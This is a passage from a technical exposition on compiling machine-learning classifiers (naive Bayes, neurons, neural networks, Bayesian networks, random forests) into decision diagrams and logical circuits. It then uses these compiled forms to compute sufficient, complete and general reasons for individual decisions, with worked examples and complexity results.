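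The compiler stores the nodes of each level with their intervals. For each new partial instance, it checks whether the running sum falls in a stored interval and builds a new node only if it doesn't.

The interval at the root gives the range over which the starting sum can move without changing any decision. In the example, every threshold above 1 and up to 2 gives the same decisions. Chan and Darwiche did the same calculation for a pregnancy classifier based on the three tests described earlier. Its prior probability of pregnancy was 0.87, but any prior from 0.684 up to 0.970 gives the same decisions.

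Two limits keep the diagram from growing as fast as the truth table. After k yes/no features there are at most $2^k$ partial instances, so there are at most $2^k$ nodes at that level. The remaining n − k features have $2^{n-k}$ settings, and as the running sum rises, the answer for each setting can switch from "no" to "yes" but never back, so the nodes at that level can represent at most $2^{n-k} + 1$ different functions. The first limit is tighter near the top of the diagram, and the second is tighter near the bottom. Together they give $O(2^{n/2})$ nodes and a running time of $O(n2^{n/2})$.

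A classifier with 30 features has about a billion instances, but its diagram has at most 98,317 nodes. Chan and Darwiche generated 100 random classifiers of this size. The diagrams averaged 66,160 nodes with random feature orders, and about 50,100 when they sorted the features by how strongly each one affects the result. Classifiers trained on real data often had diagrams even further below the bound. A mushroom classifier with 22 features and about $10^{14}$ instances had a diagram of 43,638 nodes, compared with a bound of about $10^8$.

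Some linear units have no OBDD of polynomial size, whatever the order of the features, so no compiler can make these diagrams small in every case. This follows from a nearly exponential lower bound by Takenaga and colleagues, which Chubarian and Turán cite in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They credit the $O(2^{n/2})$ size bound to Hosaka and colleagues.

### Why compiling one neuron is hard

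*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard. The proof uses the number partitioning problem, which is to decide whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Given such a list, they build a classifier with one feature per integer. The classifier adds each integer whose feature is on, subtracts each integer whose feature is off, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Flipping every feature reverses the sign of the total, so if no total is zero, the instances pair off, one positive and one negative, and exactly half are positive. If an equal split exists, it produces a total of zero, which counts as negative, so fewer than half are positive.

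The integers 1, 2 and 4 cannot be split into two groups with equal sums, and 4 of the 8 instances are positive. The integers 1, 2 and 3 can be, since 1 + 2 − 3 and −1 − 2 + 3 are both zero, and only 3 instances are positive. Counting the positive instances, which takes linear time on an OBDD, therefore shows whether an equal split exists. A fast compiler would thus give a fast algorithm for number partitioning, which is NP-complete.

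The problem is hard only when the integers are large. Suppose the weights and threshold are integers, and let W be the sum of their absolute values. The running sum then has few possible values, and Shi and colleagues show that an OBDD with O(nW) nodes can be built in O(nW) time. The construction is a grid with one row per feature and one column per possible running sum. In the four-input neuron, W is 7. A, B and C have eight possible settings, but the running sum before the test on D is always 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so that level needs at most five nodes, even before further merging.

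The savings grow quickly with the number of inputs. A neuron with 100 inputs and integer weights between −10 and 10 has at most 1,001 possible running sums at each level, so its diagram has at most about 100,000 nodes, compared with about $10^{15}$ under the general bound of $2^{50}$. The smaller bound is consistent with the hardness result because W can be exponentially large in the number of digits needed to write the weights.

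### The price of precision

To use the grid on real-valued weights, Shi and colleagues multiply them by a constant and drop the remaining decimals. Keeping one decimal place turns the three-input neuron 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 into 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, for which W is 35. Keeping two raises W to 367. Both versions compute the same function as the original, so the second decimal place makes the grid about ten times as wide here without improving accuracy.

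Shi and colleagues tested how much precision a larger neuron needs. They trained single neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels (256 inputs) and averaged the results over ten training runs. Test accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten compilations ran out of memory. The pattern was similar across all 45 pairs of handwritten digits.

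Rounding to two digits can change some of a neuron's decisions even if accuracy remains high, since two equally accurate classifiers can disagree on many inputs. The diagram is exact for the rounded neuron, but properties proved from it may not hold for the original. An engineer can avoid this problem by deploying the rounded neuron.

Chubarian and Turán instead reduce size by approximating the function. They consider tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers, in which each feature can depend on one other feature as well as on the class. For any ε > 0, they construct an OBDD that disagrees with the classifier with probability at most ε when inputs follow the distribution defined by the classifier itself. The OBDD's size and the time needed to construct it are polynomial in the number of features, the number of bits in the probabilities and 1/ε. The probability of a positive decision computed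 from this OBDD is off by at most ε. But a guarantee that holds for every input to the OBDD may not hold for the classifier, because it could fail on inputs where the two disagree.

### Wiring neurons into a network

For networks with 0/1 inputs and step activations, Shi and colleagues compile each neuron into its own circuit, then connect the circuits the way the neurons are connected. Connecting them is easy, but the combined circuit usually supports none of the fast queries.

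A network with three inputs and two hidden neurons shows why. Suppose H1 fires when A + B − C ≥ 1, and H2 fires when A + B + C ≥ 3, which requires all three inputs to be on. The output neuron fires when H1 − H2 ≥ 1, so its formula is H1 ∧ ¬H2. This formula is decomposable because H1 and H2 are different variables. But substituting the hidden neurons' circuits for H1 and H2 makes both sides of the AND gate depend on A, B and C, so the resulting circuit is not decomposable.

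The one-pass satisfiability test can then give wrong answers. If the output neuron computed H2 ∧ ¬H1 instead, the network could never fire, because H1 fires whenever H2 does. The test would still indicate that it could, because H2 and ¬H1 can each be true.

The compiler therefore has to rebuild the circuit from the inputs up. It makes an OBDD or SDD for each hidden neuron in terms of A, B and C, then combines these as the output neuron's gates require, using a routine called apply that conjoins or disjoins two diagrams. The diagrams for H1 and H2 have four and three nodes under the variable order A, B, C, so the product bound for H1 ∧ ¬H2 is 12 nodes. The result, ¬C ∧ (A ∨ B), needs only three.

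There is no such assurance for larger networks. If 50 hidden neurons have diagrams of 100 nodes each, the product bound for combining them all is $10^{100}$. Actual diagrams are usually far smaller because many of the paired nodes are equivalent, but no one can tell in advance how many. The largest diagram may also appear partway through the combination.

Some networks have no small diagram, even when every neuron is simple. Any CNF formula can be written as a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron represents a clause and fires if at least one of its literals is true, and the output neuron fires only if all the hidden neurons do. The expander formulas of Berkholz and Micun have two literals per clause, so they become networks with two-input hidden neurons and every weight equal to 1. These formulas, and therefore the networks, need exponential size as OBDDs, SDDs and structured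 d-DNNFs. Lowering the precision of the weights cannot reduce that size, because the weights are already all 1.

How a network is connected also affects how hard the first step is. Shi and colleagues compiled convolutional networks, which sweep small filters across an image, for 256-pixel images. No filter read more than nine values at a time, so they could compile every filter exactly, without rounding its weights. Before compiling, they replaced the smooth activations used in training with step functions, so the diagrams describe the network after this change. Bertossi and León, in *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, also compile binary networks. They compile them into d-DNNFs, which they use to score how much each feature contributes to a decision.

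### Learning the diagram by asking questions

One can also get a diagram of a network without combining its neurons. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, describes such a method, developed with Darwiche and Choi, for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Single neurons in these networks are easy to compile because W is small, but combining them can still produce very large diagrams.

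The method adapts Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. The adapted algorithm builds up a diagram from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is what the network outputs for a particular input, and running the network gives the answer. The second is whether the current diagram agrees with the network on every input. A SAT solver answers this by finding an input on which the two differ or proving that there is none.

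Suppose the learner is working on the three-input neuron and its current diagram outputs 1 whenever A = 1. The solver might return A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, where the diagram outputs 1 and the neuron outputs 0. This counterexample shows that A alone does not determine the output, and the learner runs the neuron a few more times to find where to add a test. The solver then checks the improved diagram. Like surrogate training, this process starts from a rough imitation, but it stops only when the solver has proved that no disagreement remains.

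Each counterexample shows that the learner has been treating two different situations as one, so the learner adds nodes only where the final diagram needs them. This avoids the oversized intermediate diagrams of the gate-by-gate method, but every equivalence check requires solving an NP-hard problem about the whole network, and the final diagram may still be too large.

To keep the task manageable, Shih compiles the network only on a region around a chosen image, such as all images that differ from it in at most six pixels. For a 16-by-16 image, that region contains about 380 billion of the roughly $10^{77}$ possible images. The diagram matches the network exactly within the region but does not describe its behaviour elsewhere.

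### Bayesian networks with dependent features

A general Bayesian network drops the naive Bayes assumption that features are independent once the class is known. It is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents. It may include hidden variables that connect the class to the features, so that two symptoms, for example, can be related because the same unobserved condition causes both.

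Running sums no longer work, because the amount a feature adds can depend on other features' values. Shih, Choi and Darwiche's 2018 paper partly overcomes this for latent-tree classifiers, which are tree-shaped networks with the class at the root and the features at the leaves. Once every feature below a branch is known, the compiler can remove that branch and adjust the probability of the class. For binary features, this gives a diagram of size $O(2^{3n/4})$, compared with $O(2^{n/2})$ for naive Bayes. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (2019) extends the approach to general Bayesian networks by processing features in blocks and reusing work when two partly filled-in classifiers are equivalent.

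In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) replace the sequence of blocks with a tree. They start from a jointree, a standard data structure for calculating probabilities in Bayesian networks. Each node holds a cluster of variables, and the variables that two neighbouring clusters share form their separator. Once the separator's values are known, the variables on one side give no further information about those on the other. The feature tree is a connected part of the jointree that contains the class and all the features.

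The algorithm starts near the class and moves outward, fixing features as it goes. At certain edges of the tree, it can check whether the features fixed so far already settle the decision. Suppose the separator is a single hidden condition H, and the features fixed so far leave these probabilities:

| | H present | H absent |
|---|---|---|
| Class "yes" | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Class "no" | 0.05 | 0.12 |

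"No" is ahead in both columns. The remaining features affect the decision only through H, so they can only change the columns' relative weights. "No" wins whatever their values, so the algorithm does not need to examine them. If the top left entry were 0.08 instead of 0.02, "yes" would be ahead when H is present, and the algorithm would have to continue.

With more than two classes, the algorithm compares the target class with each of the others. The partial instance is outside the target class if any one of the others is at least as likely as the target in every column, and inside it if the target is more likely than all of them in every column.

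The algorithm collects the instances outside the class into a DNNF. Each OR gate lists different settings of the same group of features, and an AND gate joins each setting to a circuit for the remaining features. Negating the result gives an OR-decomposable formula for the class, the form that makes explanations of single decisions fast to compute. The settings in each OR gate also exclude one another, so the DNNF is deterministic and one can count the instances in the class.

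Zhang and Darwiche tested the algorithm on 554 problems from five networks with 54 to 223 variables, using between 13 and 30 features. With a limit of four hours per problem, it solved 492, while the 2019 algorithm solved 166. The gap is all the more striking because the new program is in Python and the old one in Java, which usually runs faster. On four hard problems with 22 features, all from a network called andes, the times and sizes were:

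| Target variable | Feature tree, seconds | 2019 algorithm, seconds | Feature tree, nodes | 2019 algorithm, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 12 | 11,708 | 5 | 47 |
| CNBG | 30 | 24,374 | 2,453 | 2,893 |
| VKE | 262 | 27,495 | 1,725 | 2,107 |
| MDA | 1,936 | 26,614 | 2,894 | 5,454 |

The circuits are similar in size except for TK and MDA, so the main gain is in time. For CNBG, fewer than 2,500 nodes describe a class containing 1,719,892 of the 4,194,304 instances.

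The running time is still exponential in what Zhang and Darwiche call the compilation width, which depends on the shape of the tree and where the features are in it. On andes with all 22 features, this width averaged 27.7, compared with 40 for checking every instance separately. With binary variables, that difference is a factor of about 5,000. The benchmark has only two-class problems, because the older program cannot handle more classes, so it does not show how the running time changes as classes are added.

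### Random forests and sorting networks

A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on the class. A single tree is easy to convert, since the formula for a class is an OR of the paths that lead to it, and each path is an AND of its tests. Counting the votes is harder. With three trees, one can write out every pair that forms a majority, but with 100 trees there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 of them. Encodings for SAT solvers avoid listing these combinations by adding auxiliary variables, but the result is no longer a formula over the features alone.

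In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) count the votes with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two values and output the larger one first. When the values are zeros and ones, the larger is their OR and the smaller is their AND. A network that sorts votes is therefore a circuit of OR and AND gates, and its k-th output is 1 exactly when at least k votes are 1.

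In an example with three very small trees, the first votes "yes" if A is on, the second if B is on, and the third if C is off. The number of inputs to the sorting network must be a power of two, so we add a fourth vote that is always false.

1. The first comparator takes A and B and produces A ∨ B and A ∧ B.
2. The second takes ¬C and "false" and produces ¬C and "false".
3. The third takes the larger result of each pair, A ∨ B and ¬C. Its smaller output is (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C.
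4. The fourth takes the smaller results, A ∧ B and "false". Its larger output is A ∧ B.
5. The last comparator takes the outputs named in steps 3 and 4. Its larger output is the second value in sorted order.

The second value is true when at least two trees vote "yes", so the class formula is

[(A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C] ∨ (A ∧ B).

This is the three-input neuron again.

With more than two classes, the number of votes for a class does not determine whether it wins. In a forest of ten trees and three classes, four votes win if the other two classes get three each, but lose if one of them gets five. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare classes two at a time. In a forest of n trees, class i gets at least as many votes as class j exactly when the number of trees that vote for i plus the number that do not vote for j is at least n. In the losing case, 4 trees vote for the first class and 5 do not vote for the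 winner, which makes 9, one short of 10. For each rival class, the circuit sorts the 2n true-or-false values that make up this sum and takes the n-th output. It then joins the results for all rivals with AND gates.

The formula for a class has size $O(S + nk\log^2 n)$, where n is the number of trees, k the number of classes and S the total size of the trees' formulas. Tied votes can put an instance in more than one class, though this happened for fewer than 1% of instances in the tests.

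Ji and Darwiche compared their circuits with published results for algebraic decision diagrams, which resemble OBDDs except that their final nodes can hold any value, such as a class or a vote count. The trees had a maximum depth of four.

| Dataset | Trees | Sorting-network circuits, nodes | Seconds | Algebraic decision diagram, nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waveform-21 | 15 | 2,202 | 0.08 | 33,892,041 | 593 |
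| segment | 15 | 8,734 | 0.55 | 9,216,490 | 1,631 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 3,836 | 0.24 | 9,124,186 | 2,544 |
| ecoli | 100 | 83,106 | 7.11 | 1,109,022 | 3,297 |
| iris | 100 | 25,125 | 2.05 | 1,802 | 2.58 |
| xd6 | 100 | 4,610 | 0.20 | 46 | 0.22 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 100 | 4,100 | 0.21 | 15 | 0.16 |
| threeOf9 | 100 | 4,680 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.12 |

The times for the older diagrams were measured on a different computer, so small differences mean little, but a factor of several thousand is too large to be due to hardware. A newer kind of decision graph compiles about 13 times faster than the algebraic diagrams on average, but is about three times as large. Even with 1,000 trees, Ji and Darwiche's slowest forest took 324 seconds and produced 3.8 million nodes.

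The older diagrams were smaller on the datasets in the last four rows. A decision diagram merges parts that behave identically, so its size reflects how complicated the forest's overall function is. The sorting network contains a copy of every tree, even if the trees together compute something very simple. On threeOf9, for example, a diagram with three nodes represents the function computed by a forest with 2,830 nodes.

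### The second conversion

The circuits from the sorting network are small partly because they satisfy few structural constraints. In the three-tree formula, both branches of the top OR contain A and B, so the circuit is not OR-decomposable. Both branches are also true when A and B are on and C is off, so it is not deterministic. In larger forests, different trees usually test the same features, so the AND gates are not decomposable either. The circuits describe the forest correctly, but they do not support linear-time explanation queries.

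Ji and Darwiche therefore convert them to decision graphs that obey what they call the weak test-once property. A path can test the same feature more than once, but every outcome of a later test must still be possible. For example, a path that has established that an applicant is under 40 can then test whether the applicant is under 30, but it cannot include a branch for applicants over 50. To build the graph, the program runs the same sorting network with a version of apply in place of each AND and OR gate. Along each path, it tracks which values remain possible for each feature and drops the branches that have become impossible.

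Ji and Darwiche know of no useful bound on the cost of this conversion, and in practice it varies enormously. Averaged over the classes, the results for six of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Trees | Circuit before conversion, nodes | After conversion, nodes | Seconds to build converted form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 100 | 2,062 | 22 | 0.5 |
| iris | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 |
| banknote | 100 | 3,080 | 1,783 | 14.4 |
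| waveform-21 | 9 | 551 | 341,053 | 156 |
| ann-thyroid | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |

The number of trees in a forest is a poor predictor of how hard it is to compile. A hundred trees on the four features of iris compile to about a hundred nodes, while nine trees on the 21 features of waveform-21 compile to hundreds of thousands. Ji and Darwiche compiled forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 datasets, all with a depth limit of four.

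Unless P = NP, no algorithm can convert every forest into a weak test-once graph in polynomial time. Given a CNF formula with m clauses, one can make a small tree for each clause that votes "yes" when the clause is true, then add m − 1 trees that always vote "no". A majority of the 2m − 1 trees votes "yes" exactly when every clause is true. The sorting network turns this forest into a circuit in polynomial time. Converting it to a weak test-once graph that quickly would solve the satisfiability problem, because satisfiability is easy to check on such a graph.

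## Why this decision: sufficient reasons

One use of a compiled classifier is to explain a single decision. On the instance A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the three-input neuron gets one more vote than it needs to fire, so an explanation doesn't need to list all three values. A sufficient reason keeps just enough of the instance's values to guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take.

### Prime implicants

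A term is an AND of literals, such as A ∧ ¬C. It is an implicant of a formula if every instance that satisfies the term also satisfies the formula. It is a prime implicant if dropping any one of its literals makes it no longer an implicant. The notion goes back to a 1952 paper by the logician W. V. Quine on simplifying truth functions. The neuron has three prime implicants: A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬C and B ∧ ¬C. Each secures two of the three votes, and no single vote is enough. The term A ∧ B ∧ ¬C is an implicant but not a prime one.

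*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason for a positive decision as a prime implicant of the "yes" formula that agrees with the instance. For a negative decision, it uses the "no" formula. The instance A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 agrees with all three of the neuron's prime implicants, so the decision has three sufficient reasons. When all three inputs are on, the neuron also fires, but A ∧ B is the only sufficient reason because the other two prime implicants require C to be off. When A is off and the other two inputs are on, the neuron does not fire, and the sufficient reason is ¬A ∧ C.

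Sufficient reasons can be long. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) gives the example of parity, which outputs 1 when an even number of features are on. Changing any one feature changes the output, so the only sufficient reason for a decision is the whole instance. Yet parity has a very small OBDD, with 2n − 1 nodes for n features. A classifier can therefore be easy to compile and still have no useful sufficient reasons.

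At the other extreme, Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has a reason with at most k features, then $2k^k$ reasons are enough to explain every decision, however many features there are. For k = 2, the limit is eight reasons, and the neuron needs six, three for firing and three for not firing. Decision trees of depth k always have reasons with at most k features, while linear classifiers, random forests and neural networks may need reasons whose length grows in proportion to the number of features.

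### Finding one reason

A greedy algorithm finds a sufficient reason by deleting values from the instance:

1. Start with all of the instance's values.
2. Pick a value not yet tried, and test whether the others still guarantee the decision.
3. If they do, delete the value for good. If they don't, keep it.
4. Stop when every value has had its turn.

For the neuron, suppose the algorithm tries A first. Conditioning on B = 1 and C = 0 makes the formula true whatever A is, so the algorithm drops A. It keeps B because, with only C = 0 fixed, the neuron would not fire if A and B were both off. It also keeps C, because B = 1 alone does not guarantee the decision. The result is B ∧ ¬C. Trying B first gives A ∧ ¬C, and trying C first gives A ∧ B, so a user who would prefer to leave a feature out of the explanation can have the algorithm try it early.

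One pass is enough because adding values to a set that guarantees the decision never removes the guarantee, so a value that was needed in a larger set is still needed after later deletions. The algorithm therefore needs only n implicant tests, which take polynomial time on an OBDD or a d-DNNF. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that the same holds for SDDs. The test negates the SDD if the decision was positive, conditions it on the chosen values, and checks whether the result is satisfiable.

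### The smallest reason

The greedy algorithm returns a reason from which no feature can be removed, but a different, shorter reason may exist. For example, if the function is X ∨ (Y1 ∧ … ∧ Y9), all ten features are on, and the algorithm tries X first, it deletes X and returns the nine Y features, although X alone is a sufficient reason.

Deciding whether there is a reason with at most k features is NP-complete even for decision trees. It is in NP because one can guess a set of values and test it. It is NP-hard by reduction from vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of finding the fewest nodes of a graph that touch every edge. The reduction builds a decision tree with one feature per node and one selector feature per edge. The tree tests the selectors in turn. At the first one that is on, it tests the features for that edge's two nodes and outputs 1 if either is on. If no selector is on,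 it outputs 1.

In the instance with every node feature on and every selector off, a sufficient reason must include, for each edge, either one of its ends or its selector. A selector covers only one edge, so replacing it with one of that edge's ends never makes the reason longer. The smallest reason is therefore the same size as the smallest vertex cover. The tree has only three tests per edge. It can test its features in a single order, which makes it an OBDD as well, so the problem is also NP-hard for OBDDs and d-DNNFs.

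For unrestricted formulas, even checking whether a given prime implicant has a shorter alternative is hard. Liem and Dubslaff (2026) note in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

### Whether a feature matters

Huang and Marques-Silva describe a recruitment classifier that accepts graduates of a top university if they are young or have work experience. It also accepts any man with work experience. It rejects Ella, who is young and has work experience but did not attend a top university. The only sufficient reason for her rejection is that she is not a graduate of a top university and not a man. An auditor would want to know whether a feature such as sex can appear in a reason for a decision.

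A feature is in every reason exactly when changing that feature alone can alter the decision, which is easy to check by rerunning the classifier. Checking whether a feature is in at least one reason can be much harder. For the neuron's decision on A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, each feature is in two of the three reasons, but changing any one feature alone does not alter the decision.

For a decision tree, there is a fast test of whether a set of the instance's feature values guarantees the decision. Each leaf with a different class has a list of the features on which the path to that leaf disagrees with the instance. A set guarantees the decision exactly when it includes the value of at least one feature from every list, because it then blocks every path to a different class. The sufficient reasons are the minimal such sets. A feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it is in a list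 that does not strictly contain another list.

In an OBDD, many paths can share a node, so there may be exponentially many lists. The question is still in NP because, as Huang and Marques-Silva show, it is enough to find a set of values that guarantees the decision but no longer does when the feature is removed. Every sufficient reason inside that set must contain the feature, and the greedy algorithm can extract one. A SAT solver can search for the set using two copies of the classifier. A more direct encoding, which also requires the set to be minimal, needs one copy per feature plus one more and is much slower in practice.

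A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the question is NP-hard for OBDDs. The OBDD's features are the feature in question (t), a selector for each clause, and one feature for each literal (x and ¬x for every variable x). If t is on, the OBDD finds the first selector that is on and outputs 1 if at least one literal in that selector's clause is on. If no selector is on, it also outputs 1. If t is off, it outputs 0 only when every selector is on and no variable has both its literals on.

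In the instance to be explained, the selectors are off and everything else is on. A reason that includes t must contain a literal from every clause, to guarantee the output when t is on. The reason cannot contain a selector or both features of a variable, because either would guarantee the output even when t is off, making t unnecessary. Literals can be chosen this way exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

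### Listing every reason

de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, give an algorithm that returns k prime implicants of a decision-DNNF in time polynomial in k and the circuit's size. Given any partial list, it finds another prime implicant or confirms that the list is complete. A user can therefore stop after a few. That matters because some functions of n variables have on the order of $3^n/n$ prime implicants, more than they have instances.

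Surprisingly, listing only the prime implicants that agree with one instance seems to be harder than listing all of them. When an algorithm computes all the prime implicants from the bottom of the circuit up, each gate has at least as many as any of its branches, so no intermediate list is longer than the final one. But when it computes only the reasons behind a single decision, a gate can have far fewer than one of its branches. Suppose that when X is on, the output is 1 only if all other features are on, and that when X is off, the function has exponentially many reasons. With every feature on, the decision has just one sufficient reason, the values of all features other than X, but an algorithm that first lists the reasons for each branch does exponential work to find it.

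de Colnet and Marquis show that a different algorithm is unlikely to be easy to find. If one could list the sufficient reasons from an OBDD or a decision tree in time polynomial in the size of the input and the length of the list, one could do the same for minimal hitting sets. These are the minimal sets that share an element with every set in a given collection. Whether that is possible was already a long-standing question when they wrote.

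| Question about one decision | Decision tree | OBDD | d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is there a reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this feature in every reason? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Is this feature in some reason? | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| List all reasons | at least as hard as minimal hitting sets | at least as hard as minimal hitting sets | at least as hard as minimal hitting sets |

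An algorithm that takes a shortcut by using a prime implicant cover can miss some sufficient reasons. A cover is a set of prime implicants whose OR is equivalent to the function, and it may not include every prime implicant. Darwiche and Hirth give the example (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z). Its two terms form a cover, but X ∧ Y is also a prime implicant. When all three features are on, an algorithm that uses this cover finds the reason X ∧ Z but misses X ∧ Y.

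### The complete reason

The complete reason for a decision is the OR of all its sufficient reasons or, equivalently, the weakest NNF formula that uses only the instance's literals and implies the decision. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate it with a college that admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and either have applied before, have good grades or have work experience. Greg passed, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. The complete reason for admitting him is that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience.

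Greg's complete reason stands for two sufficient reasons, but a short complete reason can stand for many more. If a complete reason joins ten such either-or conditions with AND, and no two conditions share a feature, it has 20 literals and 1,024 sufficient reasons.

In 2021 Darwiche and Marquis introduced an operator for computing complete reasons, called universal literal quantification. For a binary feature A and a formula Δ, it is

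∀A · Δ = (Δ | A) ∧ (A ∨ (Δ | ¬A)),

where Δ | A means Δ conditioned on A = 1. If A is on, the result is true whenever Δ is. If A is off, it is true only if Δ would be true with A on as well as off. The operator therefore removes the instances that are in the class only because A is off. Applying it for every literal of an instance, in any order, gives the complete reason.

The operator distributes over AND gates, and over OR gates whose branches share no variables. Applying it to an OR-decomposable circuit with binary features therefore only requires replacing every literal that contradicts the instance with "false", which takes linear time. For a patient with a positive scan, a positive blood test and a negative urine test, the pregnancy formula S ∨ (B ∧ U) reduces to S, so the scan is the complete reason.

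The neuron's formula [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B] is not OR-decomposable, and the shortcut of replacing C with "false" gives the wrong answer ¬C ∧ (A ∨ B), which omits the reason A ∧ B. The equivalent formula (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C) is OR-decomposable, and here it is also the complete reason.

Darwiche and Hirth have another linear-time method for OBDDs and decision-DNNFs. To each decision gate (X ∧ α) ∨ (¬X ∧ β), they add a third branch, α ∧ β, which does not change the function. Then they set the literals that contradict the instance to false. On the neuron's OBDD, this gives [A ∧ (B ∨ ¬C)] ∨ (B ∧ ¬C), which includes all three reasons. Without the third branches, it would give only A ∧ B.

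The prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons. They are simpler to extract than those of an ordinary formula because all the literals come from one instance, so no variable appears both with and without a negation. To find them, one can multiply the formula out into an OR of terms and delete every term that contains another. For the neuron, this gives A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬C and B ∧ ¬C. Multiplying out can still take exponential time.

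Ji and Darwiche measured this last step on their compiled random forests, explaining up to 100 test decisions per dataset:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Seconds to compile a class | Average reasons per decision | Average seconds to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 | 3.50 | 0.03 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,155 | 40.33 | 1.3 |
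| ring | 20 | 25 | 512 | 132.04 | 7.4 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 | 761.00 | 77.3 |

A forest that takes a long time to compile may still have few reasons for each decision. The ann-thyroid forest took 37 minutes per class to compile on average, but a typical decision had only three or four reasons. The ionosphere forest took a fifth of that time per class, but its decisions had 761 reasons on average, more than anyone would read.

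### Features with more than two values

When a feature has several values, a sufficient reason can only keep the instance's exact value or drop the feature. Ji and Darwiche give the example of a classifier that predicts susceptibility to a disease from age, blood type and weight. It outputs "yes" for Susan, who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. The sufficient reasons are her age with her blood type, and her age with her weight. The first reason doesn't show that blood type B, together with her age, would also guarantee a "yes".

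The general reason may use any literal that the instance implies, such as "blood type A or B". As a result, it is at least as weak as the complete reason, and often weaker. For Susan, it requires an age of at least 55 and one of the following:

- she is overweight;
- her blood type is A or B;
- she is overweight or underweight, and her blood type is A, B or AB.

Each line, together with the age condition, is a prime implicant. The third is not very useful because it mentions both weight and blood type, when the others show that either is enough. General sufficient reasons are the prime implicants that remain after discarding any that mentions all the features of another plus at least one more. Susan has two, age with "overweight" and age with "blood type A or B".

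The difference is especially large for numeric features. Darwiche considers a person aged 42 with a body-mass index of 28, and the decision tree that compares age with 18 and 40 and the index with 25, 27 and 30. The complete reason is an age of at least 40 and an index from 27 up to 30, which only restates the intervals containing the person's age and index. The general reason is much more informative. It requires either an age of at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or an age of at least 40 with an index of at least 25. The general reason can also be computed in linear time on an OR-decomposable circuit. If all features are binary, the general and complete reasons are the same.

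### Inputs that cannot occur

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur. Darwiche describes a convolutional network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in images of 256 pixels. For one image of a zero, three white pixels are a sufficient reason, so the network outputs "zero" for all $2^{253}$ images with those three pixels white, almost all of which are noise. One can object that a guarantee about noise is irrelevant to handwriting, and that requiring it makes reasons longer than necessary.

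One reply is to add a feasibility constraint, a formula κ that is true on the inputs that can occur. A set of values then only has to guarantee the decision on feasible inputs. If Δ is the class formula, the reasons are the prime implicants of ¬κ ∨ Δ that agree with the instance. Cooper and Amgoud studied explanations under such constraints in 2023.

Suppose the neuron's input C can be on only when A is on. Without this rule, B = 1 does not guarantee that the neuron fires, because it doesn't fire when A = 0, B = 1, C = 1. The rule excludes that input, which is the only counterexample, so B alone becomes a sufficient reason. A ∧ ¬C remains a sufficient reason, but A ∧ B and B ∧ ¬C are no longer minimal.

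The greedy algorithm works as before, but now tests whether κ ∧ ¬Δ is unsatisfiable after conditioning on the chosen values. This requires compiling κ ∧ ¬Δ first, and the result can be much larger than the circuits for κ and ¬Δ, especially if they are DNNFs. If κ is left as an ordinary formula, the hard computation happens at each query instead. Even for a decision tree with a single test on X, deciding whether the constraint alone guarantees "yes" means deciding whether κ ∧ ¬X is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-complete.

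The guarantee also covers only inputs that satisfy the constraint. A mistyped form or a deliberate attack can produce an input that the constraint wrongly excludes, and the reason may not hold for it. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true on exactly the images that look like digits. Another reply to the objection is to require only that the chosen values make the decision highly probable, which turns the test into a counting query.

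Constraints also produce useless prime implicants. In the neuron example, ¬κ ∨ Δ has a third prime implicant, ¬A ∧ C, which no feasible input satisfies. It still appears when one lists the prime implicants for a whole class. Existing programs list them all and then discard the useless ones one by one, which is slow when there are exponentially many.

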